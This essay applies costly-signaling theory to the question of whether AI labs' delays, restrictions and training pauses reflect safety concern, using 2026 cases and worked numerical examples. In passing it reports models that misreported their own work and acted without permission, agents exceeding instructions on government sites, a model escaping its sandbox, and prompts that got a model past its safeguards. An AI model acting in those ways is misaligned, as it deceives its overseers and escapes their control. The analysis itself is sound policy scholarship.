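# How to tell whether an AI lab holds back out of concern for safety: tests from the theory of costly signals

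## What it means for an AI lab to hold back, and why its motive matters

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, sometimes build a model and then withhold it, release it late, or release it only to selected customers. They often say they do this for safety, but outsiders cannot observe their motives. A lab may withhold a model because it fears that criminals would use it to break into computers, because it lacks the chips to run the model for millions of users, or because it knows the model is not good enough to sell. Signaling theory, which economists and biologists developed to study what costly acts reveal about those who perform them, gives outsiders some ways to tell these cases apart.

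In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with his staff a voluntary safety pause that he hoped to coordinate with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Training runs and paying subscribers compete for much the same chips, so a pause could have eased the shortage as well as the danger. Altman's worry may still have been sincere, but a pause on its own would have been poor evidence of it.

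### What counts as restraint

Restraint is a lab's choice to delay, limit, cancel or not train a model that it could have trained or released, so a company without the money or skill to build a model shows no restraint by not building it.

The simplest way for a lab to hold back is to delay a release. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, one whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run. Altman said that the team needed more time to check "high-risk areas" and gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). His colleague Aidan Clark added that such a model "can't be deprecated", meaning that the company cannot take it back once people have downloaded it. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported the release on August 5, less than four weeks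 after the delay was announced.

A lab can also limit who gets a model. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for computer security work, only to approved users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026). Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Mythos in April. Or a lab can refuse particular uses of a model it otherwise sells freely. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt describes how Anthropic fell out with the Trump administration because it wanted contract terms that would bar the Department of Defense from a few uses.

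Cancellation is rarer. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model finished hard tasks without help more often than earlier ones did, but that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and pushed ahead without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, wrote of a delay. The distinction is blurry because OpenAI moved its effort to later models that it expected to be more capable still. If a better successor arrives soon, a lab loses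 little more by cancelling a model than by delaying it.

A lab can also hold back before it has a model to release. A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) went beyond their instructions on US government websites. It promised to resume only once it had further safeguards. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was its second halt in three months. The earlier one followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in that attack, an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a further reason, which is early evidence that a coming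 model might reach "Critical", a danger level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who writes on the subject in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of slowing down, either of which can take any of these forms. A lab that is ahead can slow down without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can also slow down knowing that others will overtake it, which amounts to dropping out of the race. The two look alike from outside while the lab is still ahead.

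### Business reasons for the same acts

A lab with no concern for anyone's safety would still hold models back at times.

A lab may hold back a model because it has too little computing power to offer it. Altman gave this reason, without mentioning danger, in August 2025, when he said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5, then its newest, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity" (Fortune, 2025).

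A lab may hold back a model because the product is unfinished. This explanation fits the case of GPT-6.1 Astra nearly as well as the official one, because an assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product whether or not it is dangerous.

A lab may delay a release to see what a rival launches first. OpenAI was rumored to have delayed its open-weight model because of Kimi K2, a competing open model. Gizmodo reproduced a post by Yuchen Jin, who doubted this and had heard instead that OpenAI found a big problem just before release. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, treated the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese open models. The rumors are weak evidence, and a problem found late could have been a safety problem, but nobody outside the company could rule out any of these explanations.

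Miles Brundage notes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that companies fear legal as well as commercial harm when they decide how much to disclose about their systems. The same fear can also affect whether they release a system.

Finally, limiting access to a model can advertise it, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds very powerful. Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's limits on Mythos "fear-based marketing", in a remark that TechCrunch reported and Machine Herald (2026) repeated. Days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, also with limits.

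### Why the choice has to be the lab's own

The most drastic withdrawal of a model in 2026 shows almost nothing about the developer's motives. On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. That Friday, it switched both off for every customer.

It did so because the US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals away from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's note, says that Anthropic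 had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable past its safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them completed it. The order's legal basis was also questionable. It was an "is informed" requirement, a confidential notice that a named company now needs an export license, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone type questions to a model counts as exporting it. The government lifted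 the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

Even if Anthropic had cared only about profit, it would have switched the models off to avoid prosecution. The shutdown was therefore no evidence of concern for safety, and an observer who didn't know about the order would have badly misread it. Observers can learn more from Anthropic's other choices around the launch, because no one forced them. For example, Anthropic had already decided to keep customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and Masnick writes that this scared away some large companies.

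Compulsion also comes in degrees. Later that month OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. The Information likened the rollout to Anthropic's handling of Mythos in April, but Altman told his staff that the government had asked for the restriction. OpenAI said in its announcement that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described the step as voluntary. Yet Tom's Hardware cites sources who say that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had just forced Anthropic's models offline, phoned Altman to warn him against releasing without approval. How much can be inferred from OpenAI's restraint depends on what Altman thought would happen if he refused, and it is hard to call his choice free when Lutnick had just punished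 a competitor.

### Who needs to know the motive

Rival labs have the most direct use for the answer, because it bears on whether they should hold back too. Carlsmith explains the logic with a race between two countries to build superintelligent AI. Suppose a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50 percent if it builds first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If it expects the competitor to rush, it has reason to rush too, because doing so lowers the risk from 60 percent to 50 and leads to a world it prefers if humanity survives. If it expects the competitor to wait, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50, which may well not be worth it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which each side does best by doing what the other does. Each side's choice therefore depends heavily on what it believes about the other.

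The figures are only illustrative, and Carlsmith grants that a player who does not believe in the danger will rush whatever the others do, so a competitor's motive matters. A lab that has paused because it lacks chips will start again when they arrive, and a rival that paused to match it will have lost ground for nothing. A lab that has paused out of concern is more likely to stay paused, so a rival takes less risk by matching it.

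Governments have to decide how far they can rely on labs' promises. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic failed to do so. An executive order that President Trump had signed earlier in June relies more on goodwill, since it asks labs to give the government early access to new models voluntarily. Officials who trust a lab's motives can accept voluntary arrangements, but those who don't will want inspections and penalties. Brundage, writing before the 2024 US election, expected distrust and corner-cutting to prevail unless developers found ways to prove that their work did not endanger others.

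By late 2026, the matter had become urgent for the labs' own staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether, and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. An employee deciding whether to quit or speak out would want to know whether that is true.

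Customers and investors have money at stake in why a lab holds a model back. A business that wants to build on a restricted model needs to guess when the restriction will end, and a shortage of chips ends in a different way from a safety problem. An investor may see a safety restriction as profit thrown away and a chip shortage as a weak supply of hardware. OpenAI evidently thought that investors would care about the reason. According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, it told its own investors that Anthropic had held Mythos back for lack of computing power, though as a competitor OpenAI was not a neutral judge.

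### Motive as a question of what would have happened otherwise

A lab's restraint is safety-motivated if the lab would not have held back without its concern about harm to others, and commercially convenient if it would have held back for business reasons alone. The test is to imagine the lab without that concern but with the same chips, rivals and lawyers, and ask whether it would have released the model. This is more useful than asking what the company "really" wanted, because a company contains many people, each with several reasons.

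This definition may seem unfair to a lab that is sincerely worried but also short of chips. If the shortage would have stopped the release anyway, the restraint counts as commercially convenient, because the definition classifies acts, not the sincerity behind them. The phrase "harm to others" also excludes a lab that fears only a scandal or a lawsuit, since that lab is protecting itself.

In practice, whether a lab holds back out of concern for safety is usually a matter of degree. If a lab delays a model by ten weeks, and a lack of chips alone would have delayed it by six, then concern accounts for the other four. Masnick guessed that Anthropic's early caution over Mythos was "somewhere in between" marketing hype and proper care. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* considers why, as cynics ask, a company that thought Mythos so dangerous would release Fable at all, and finds Anthropic's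 conduct quite understandable given its economic position. GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case. It was better than its predecessors at work that customers pay for but less truthful with them about that work. To judge OpenAI's motive, one would have to know whether it would have released the same model if only sales had counted.

A lab with a good motive can still be wrong about the danger. This problem is especially serious when many labs judge the same risk and the most optimistic one can release a model on its own (the "unilateralist's curse").

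Nobody can rerun history to see what a lab would have done without a concern for safety, so outsiders need indirect evidence. In signaling theory, which economists have put into formal models, an act reveals a trait when those who lack the trait would lose too much by copying the act. Applied to AI labs, this idea gives four tests. Observers can work out whether holding back cost the lab money, after subtracting whatever it saved. They can watch whether the lab keeps holding back after rivals have released comparable models. They can check whether it holds back even when it gains nothing from the publicity. And they can look for commitments, with a penalty for breaking them, that the lab made before it knew how much it would have to give up to keep them.

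## How a cost can reveal a motive

All four tests draw on an argument about job applicants in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Spence considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them, and so must judge them by the characteristics it can observe. He called characteristics that applicants cannot control, such as age, "indices", and those they can acquire at a cost, such as education, "signals". He asked when an employer can learn anything about an applicant's productivity from a signal.

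His example has two groups of workers. Each worker in one group is worth 1 to the employer, and each worker in the other is worth 2. Education in the example teaches nothing useful but takes money and effort. Getting y units of it costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2.

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, is productive, and so offers 2 to those who have it and 1 to everyone else. Each worker then chooses between y* and no education, because no other amount would bring a net gain. A less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, and so doesn't study if y* is more than 1. A more productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y*/2 with it, and so studies if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If y* is 1.5, a less productive worker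 would get 0.5 by studying, which is less than 1, while a more productive worker gets 1.25. The employer then finds that educated recruits are productive and keeps believing it, although education didn't make them productive.

Education works as a signal because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost both the same, both would choose between 1 and 2 − y* and make the same choice, so the employer would learn nothing wherever it set the requirement. Once the groups have split, a higher cost doesn't give the employer better information. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9, for example, only makes the productive workers poorer.

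So it would be a mistake to rank labs' acts of restraint simply by how much they cost. An act of restraint is evidence of concern if a lab without that concern would have found it too expensive. If a moderate sacrifice would already have put the commercial lab off, an enormous one adds nothing. (It does help when outsiders are unsure how much would have put the commercial lab off, which in practice they usually are.)

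Unequal costs are necessary, but Spence showed that they are not enough. If half the workers are less productive and the employer asks for less than half a unit of education, every worker gets that much, because the employer would assume that anyone without it was unproductive. Economists say that types pool when they act alike and separate when they act differently. Spence also imagined that education came only in lumps of one or three units. Even the productive workers wouldn't get three units, and one is too little to keep the others out, so no requirement separates the two groups. Labs often face similarly lumpy choices. A company either sells a model this month or it doesn't, so it can't set the cost of holding back at a level that only a concerned lab would accept.

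Spence noted that education may also stop working as a signal when it is so useful in its own right that everyone gets plenty of it. Similarly, withholding a model may not signal concern for safety if the lab has no chips to run it.

### Why a lab's word is weak evidence

Asking labs why they hold back doesn't reveal their motive, because a commercial lab that wants credit for caution will give the same answer as a concerned one and loses nothing by giving it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. In a 2025 game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor gives the example of an employer who asks applicants whether they are good workers, and everyone says yes.

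*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models cheap talk between an informed sender and a decision maker whose interests differ somewhat. The sender can still pass on coarse information, and in the most informative case, the decision maker does better as their interests get closer.

In the lecture's simple version, an adviser knows a number t between 0 and 1, which could stand for how serious a threat is. The decision maker doesn't know t but wants to choose a response equal to it. The adviser always wants a slightly stronger response, t + β, where β is the adviser's bias. If the decision maker took every report literally, the adviser would report t + β instead of t. The decision maker therefore can't take reports literally, and exact, honest reporting can't be sustained.

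A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose β is 0.1, and the adviser says "low" when the threat t is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The decision maker picks the middle of the range indicated, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An adviser who sees a threat of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, halfway between the two, and so is indifferent between the words. The adviser prefers "low" for any smaller threat and "high" for any larger one, and therefore has no reason to lie. Once β reaches 0.25, however, even this two-word message stops being credible, and the decision maker does best to ignore the adviser. Game theorists call that outcome babbling. It is always possible, however close the two sides' interests are, because an adviser who expects to be ignored has no reason to choose words carefully.

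When a lab and a government discuss how dangerous a model is, the lab may be in a position similar to the adviser's. Both want to avoid a disaster, even if they disagree about how much caution to take, so a lab that says its new model is more dangerous than the last one can be partly credible. Its statements about its own motives deserve less trust. A commercial lab wants to appear concerned at least as much as a concerned lab does, so, as with the job applicants, there is no shared interest to keep it honest.

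### The lab's choice in numbers

Restraint differs from education in that a month without sales of a model costs a concerned lab about as many dollars as it costs a commercial one. The labs differ in what they get for the money, because the concerned lab values preventing harm. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains signals between rival states in the same way, since states that care less about an issue won't pay for an expensive signal about it.

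As a rule, then, a lab holds back if

w·h > N

where h is the harm to others that the lab expects from a release, in millions of dollars, and w is the weight it gives that harm. A lab with a w of 1 minds a dollar of harm to strangers as much as a dollar of its own losses, and a lab with a w of 0 doesn't mind at all. N is the net cost of restraint:

N = R − M − K

R is the profit the lab forgoes. M is the dollar value of the reputation it gains, which might come from customers who trust it or politicians who leave it alone. K is what the lab saves by holding back, such as computing power it can use for something else or lawsuits it avoids.

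Suppose two labs each expect a release to do $100 million of harm. The commercial lab gives that harm a weight of 0.05, so its w·h is $5 million, and the concerned lab gives it a weight of 0.6, so its w·h is $60 million. The table shows what each lab does in three situations, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | R | M | K | N | Commercial lab (w·h = 5) | Concerned lab (w·h = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
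| Moderate net cost | 100 | 30 | 50 | 20 | Releases | Holds back |
| Severe chip shortage | 100 | 30 | 80 | −10 | Holds back | Holds back |
| Very profitable model | 200 | 30 | 50 | 120 | Releases | Releases |

When holding back has a moderate net cost, only the concerned lab does it, so an outsider can tell the two labs apart. In the chip shortage, holding back makes money, so both labs do it and the outsider learns nothing. With the very profitable model, holding back costs more than even the concerned lab will pay, so both labs release it. The outsider again learns nothing, and would be wrong to conclude from the release that a lab doesn't care about safety.

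The two labs act differently when N is between 5 and 60, much as Spence's workers do when the requirement is between 1 and 2. Outsiders therefore need to know all three terms. A headline figure for lost revenue gives only R, and an R of $100 million fits both the first and second rows, where the same restraint means quite different things.

We can also use the rule to work out what a lab would have done without its concern for others, by setting w to zero. The lab still holds back if N is negative. N is negative in the chip shortage, so the concerned lab's restraint there is commercially convenient. Its restraint in the first row is safety-motivated, because a lab with a w of zero would have released the model to earn the $20 million.

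Three simplifications matter later. The lab acts on the product of w and h, so a lab that cares little about others but expects a catastrophe can behave exactly like one that cares a great deal and expects a small accident. The rule also treats R, M and K as the same for both labs, though they may differ. Finally, it treats M as fixed, but M depends on how outsiders interpret the restraint, and it rises if they start to see restraint as proof of good character. If M reaches 50 in the first row, N falls to zero, and the commercial lab, whose w·h is 5, also finds it worthwhile to hold back. Restraint is then no longer evidence of a lab's motive, and outsiders who notice this will stop rewarding it.

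Reputation probably matters more to AI labs than to the workers in Spence's model. Spence chose job applicants as his example partly because they look for work too rarely to invest in a reputation for honesty. AI labs release models several times a year, so a commercial lab may accept a loss on one model to earn trust that helps it sell the next.

### From an act to a probability

In the table, an outsider who sees a lab hold back at a moderate net cost can be certain that the lab is concerned. Real outsiders have only rough estimates of N, so seeing restraint can only change how confident they are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

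Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a lab is concerned about safety. She judges that a concerned lab would hold back in this situation with probability 0.8, and a commercial lab with probability 0.2. Out of 100 such labs, 30 would be concerned, and 24 of those would hold back. The other 70 would be commercial, and 14 of those would hold back. So 24 of the 38 labs that hold back would be concerned, and if she sees the lab hold back, she should raise her estimate from 30 percent to about 63 percent.

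Then she learns that the lab is short of chips, and decides that a commercial lab would have held back with probability 0.6. Of the 70 commercial labs, 42 now hold back. Concerned labs make up 24 of the 66 that hold back, or about 36 percent, which is only slightly above her starting estimate. Anyone impressed by Altman's talk of a pause in September 2026 had reason to revise their view in the same way when they heard about OpenAI's chip shortage.

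The two versions differ only in how probable the act is from a commercial lab. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act from a concerned lab divided by its probability from a commercial lab, which is 4 in the first version (0.8 / 0.2) and about 1.33 in the second (0.8 / 0.6). A ratio of 1 means that the act is equally probable from either type and should change nobody's mind. The probability for a commercial lab is easy to neglect, because people who defend a lab tend to point out that its conduct is what one would expect of a company that cared about safety. That may be true, but it doesn't show how probable the same conduct is from a commercial lab.

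A release is also evidence. In the first version, 6 of the 30 concerned labs and 56 of the 70 commercial labs go ahead, so an outsider who sees a release should lower her estimate of the chance that the lab is concerned to about 10 percent. With the chip shortage, 6 concerned labs and 28 commercial ones go ahead, so she should lower it only to about 18 percent.

Observers can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree. A skeptic who began at 10 percent would reach about 31 percent after seeing restraint with a likelihood ratio of 4, and could fairly say that the lab was still probably commercial. One act of restraint cannot settle the two observers' disagreement about the lab's earlier record, or about companies in general.

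### Paying now and paying later

So far the lab has borne the cost of its restraint as it goes, but it can also arrange to bear a cost only if it breaks its word. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, drew this distinction for national leaders who want other countries to believe their threats and promises. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilizing troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment, so that voters at home will punish any retreat. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, traces tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s as a way for the United States to make its security commitments believable.

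In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this makes war more likely. He was puzzled that real leaders sometimes seem to bluff. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offered a possible explanation. Mobilization costs money whatever happens next, but it also raises the chance of winning a war, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. In his model, which includes both effects, leaders can bluff. Labs' signals are mostly mixed too, so a lab might be bluffing even if its signal was expensive.

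Adding a penalty to the lab's choice shows how the two kinds of signal differ. Suppose that in the first row of the table, where N is 20, the lab has promised to hold back and would lose $30 million if it broke the promise. Releasing the model would then earn it $20 million and cost it $30 million, so even the commercial lab keeps its word. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing about the lab's type from seeing it keep the promise, and learns more from its earlier decision to make the promise. A concerned lab gives up nothing by promising, since it would have held back anyway. A commercial lab that promises ends up $15 million worse off than if it had stayed free to release (the net cost of $20 million, less the $5 million at which it values the harm avoided). It will therefore promise only if doing so brings an extra benefit worth more than $15 million.

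In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek argued that Fearon's pair, sinking costs and tying hands, was incomplete. The two differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these properties gives four mechanisms. Besides sunk costs and tied-hands costs, there are installment costs, which the sender will incur in the future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs now but can partly recover by keeping its word. Building a nuclear base abroad to reassure an ally sinks a cost, and running the base for decades adds installments. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because the state pays for them up front, but they reduce its losses in a war if it carries out its threat to fight.

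CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The table gives one example from the report for each mechanism.

| | The sender pays whatever it does next | The cost depends on what the sender does next |
|---|---|---|
| **The sender pays now** | Sunk cost: building facilities to test AI models | Reducible cost: investing in models whose workings people can interpret |
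| **The sender pays later** | Installment cost: keeping account of how data centers use their AI chips | Tied-hands cost: a public commitment to test and evaluate models |

These examples vary a good deal in how much they would reveal about a lab. A testing facility is expensive, but it also catches faults that would annoy customers, so a commercial lab might build one anyway, and part of the price belongs in K. More interpretable models have a similar problem, but they offer a better chance of telling the types apart, because the money spent on them is mostly wasted unless the lab studies its models before release and recovers some of it by avoiding accidents.

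Installment costs raise a different problem, which Quek calls time inconsistency, because the sender may stop paying. Some installments are safe from this, for instance when dismantling a base would cost more than maintaining it, but others need a further commitment to back them up. Most delays of AI models need one, because the lab loses revenue each month and can end the loss at any time by releasing the model. (CSET treats Anthropic's 2022 delay of its chatbot Claude as an installment cost.) OpenAI's open-ended delay of its open-weight model in 2025 lasted less than four weeks, though it might have looked like many months of lost business. An open-ended delay should earn credit only for the time that has already passed, plus any further time that the lab has made it costly to cut short.

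A public commitment costs a lab something only if the lab breaks it and somebody notices and punishes the breach. If the promise is too vague for anyone to tell whether the lab has broken it, the expected penalty is close to zero and the promise is cheap talk.

CSET's general definition describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. This is slightly misleading because it fits tied-hands costs but not sunk costs, which the sender has already paid and which don't rise if it backs down. A lab that has spent heavily on testing has shown something about what it valued at the time, but that spending gives it no reason to hold back the next model.

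CSET also warns that companies may count costs differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional. Both warnings apply to outsiders who try to estimate N. A three-month delay may ruin a startup that needs to impress investors before its next funding round, but barely affect a large company with other products.

### Faked signals and worn-out ones

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Sarita Rosenstock (2023) applies biologists' ideas about animals that imitate one another's signals to the signals by which AI developers show, or appear to show, that their work benefits society. Rosenstock asks how easily a developer could send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how the signal's meaning depends on context and drifts over time.

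Gazelles that see a predator often leap high into the air. This signal is hard to fake because only an agile animal can do it. Poisonous frogs warn predators off with bright colors, but some harmless frogs have the same colors and get the same protection. Rosenstock treats fakeability and cost as two ways of describing the same thing, since a signal that is hard to fake would cost an impostor too much.

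A lab would find it fairly hard to fake keeping a model off the market, because customers can see that they cannot buy it. But it could falsely claim that the model was worth selling. A company with a disappointing model could announce that it was too dangerous to release, and outsiders who had never used the model would struggle to prove otherwise. Evidence about the withheld model therefore matters. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it published a 244-page account of the model and let selected technology partners use it, which would have been awkward if Anthropic had invented the model's abilities.

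Rosenstock says that statements of ethical commitment cannot show ethical intent on their own, because a company can publish them whatever it intends to do. The employees who draft a set of principles may be honest about their own intentions, but the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do if the people who decide on releases are under other pressures. A company can also mislead without saying anything untrue, for example by reporting a safety test on which its model did well and leaving out a related one on which it did badly.

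Context, such as a shortage of chips, changes what an act means even when nobody is faking. Outsiders can often learn the context from things the lab never meant as signals. Rosenstock points out that people can interpret everything a company visibly does, whether or not the company intended it to be interpreted. OpenAI stopped new sign-ups for ChatGPT Pro, presumably to ration its chips, and this gave outsiders a better estimate of K than any statement about safety could have.

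The drift in meaning is harder to guard against. Rosenstock links it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In a well-known story, British colonial officials offered a bounty for dead cobras to reduce their number, and people began to breed cobras. If governments and customers reward labs for delaying models, some labs will delay models to get the reward. This happened in the numerical example, where the commercial lab began to hold back too when M rose from 30 to 50.

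A signal can stay credible despite some cheating. A shopper who buys a 5-kilogram bag of rice and finds 2 kilograms in it will stop trusting that shop, but will still believe labels elsewhere if such frauds are rare. But there are only a handful of leading AI labs, so a single lab faking its concern for safety would be a large share of the market. Rosenstock suggests relying on many indicators instead of one, since a lab can learn to satisfy any single measure more easily than several that respond to different things.

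Signals can also become too expensive. Rosenstock notes that a costly signal may be incompatible with success in a competitive market, as with the very profitable model in the third row of the table. If labs had to give up most of their income to prove their concern, few would do it, and those that did might not last long enough to influence anyone.

### Taking the option away

A costly signal leaves the sender free to change its mind. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) compare such signals with what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that make the feared act difficult or impossible later. They write about states and use "restraint" in a narrower sense. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Some of the obstacles they find also apply to companies.

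One obstacle is called the power shift problem. A sender's behavior today may be a poor guide to how it will behave once it is much stronger, and a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial then. An aggressive state could accept the costs of appearing peaceful, wait until it had an overwhelming advantage, and then attack. Sunk costs and installment costs are nearly useless against this plan, because the aggressive state has more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping its adversaries calm in the meantime, and so will accept costs at least as high.

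AI labs present a corresponding danger. The table assumed that both labs gain the same reputation from holding back. But suppose the commercial lab plans to use the trust it earns, for example to avoid regulation until it is too far ahead for anyone to catch. Trust might then be worth 60 to it and only 30 to the concerned lab. In the first row, the commercial lab's net cost of restraint falls from 20 to −10, so it holds back, while the concerned lab does the same at a cost of 20. Spence's condition no longer holds, because the signal now costs less for the type it was supposed to exclude. This is a worse problem than ordinary publicity-seeking, and it grows with the prize a lab expects to win later. Its seriousness depends on whether any lab could get so far ahead that it no longer needed anyone's good opinion. Patell and Guest regard the equivalent advantage for a state as speculative.

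Their other obstacle is the type shift problem. Signaling models usually assume that the sender's hidden trait stays the same, but governments change, and so do the people in them. A company can replace its chief executive or take on impatient investors, and power may change what its leaders want. Even a perfectly convincing signal from 2026 may therefore not reveal the lab's motives in later years.

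Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals in these conditions. A state could place assets in escrow with a third party and get them back only if it kept its promise. Unlike a loss of reputation, this penalty would not depend on voters being angry about a broken promise to a foreign adversary. But the assets would have to be worth more than the state could gain by cheating, and few governments would agree to hand over that much. A lab could in principle post a bond on similar terms, but it would also have to be willing to put up more than it could gain by cheating.

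A foreclosure guarantee removes one of the choices, so there is no need to compare costs and benefits. One proposal is to build AI systems that would refuse to help design overwhelming weapons even if their own operators asked. If this worked and adversaries could confirm it, they would no longer need to guess at American motives. A lab might attempt something similar by destroying every copy of a model's parameters. It could not then release that model, even under a new chief executive or in a bad financial year, although it could train another.

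Nobody can yet offer a strong guarantee of this kind. Developers cannot reliably make AI systems refuse requests, since users have found ways around safeguards. A system that stayed within its limits might also help build a successor that did not. Outsiders would have to verify that no unrestricted system existed anywhere, which Patell and Guest think could require intrusive monitoring of computing power across the country. If a lab said it had destroyed a model, someone would have to confirm that no copy had survived.

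## First test: does the restraint lose the lab money?

To apply this test, an outsider needs to estimate R, the profit a lab forgoes by holding a model back, and K, what it saves by doing so. The easiest figure to find or guess is what customers would have spent on the model, but this is almost always too high to use as R.

Some of those customers would otherwise have paid for the lab's older models, so the outsider has to subtract those sales. She also has to subtract the cost of running the new model. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to provide to one more customer, but an AI model uses chip time for every answer, and a very large model tends to use a lot.

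Suppose a new model would bring in $500 million a month, but $300 million of that would come from customers switching from the lab's older models. Releasing it would then add $200 million a month to sales. Suppose it also needs more chips than the older models, and the extra chips rent for $130 million a month. The table shows what the lab loses by holding the model back, in millions of dollars a month, depending on how busy its chips are.

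| The lab's chips | Sales the release would add | Value of the extra chips in other uses | Loss from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, but already paid for | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Rented as needed | 200 | 130 | 70 |
| All busy, with customers waiting | 200 | 220 | −20 |

A lab with idle chips under a long contract pays for them whether or not it releases the model, so it loses the whole $200 million. A lab that rents chips as it needs them saves the rent. A lab whose chips are all busy would have to take them away from other work that earns $220 million, so it is $20 million a month better off holding back. (In that last row R is 70, and K is 90, the amount by which the chips' earnings exceed their rent.)

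Companies with far more chips than Anthropic face the same choice. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, who told investors that the company's cloud business would have grown over 40 percent if it had received all the chips installed in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had kept some for its own products and researchers.

If a lab delays a model's release from April to June, a company that wanted it for April's work will have done that work some other way, but a company planning a long project may start later and still buy it. The lab's loss depends more on how long the model can earn money before something better replaces it. If the lab's own next model will replace it six months after release, whenever that is, the delay costs little because the model still earns money for six months. If rivals will catch up in October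 whatever the lab does, the delay cuts those six months to four, and the lab loses the months in which it could have charged most.

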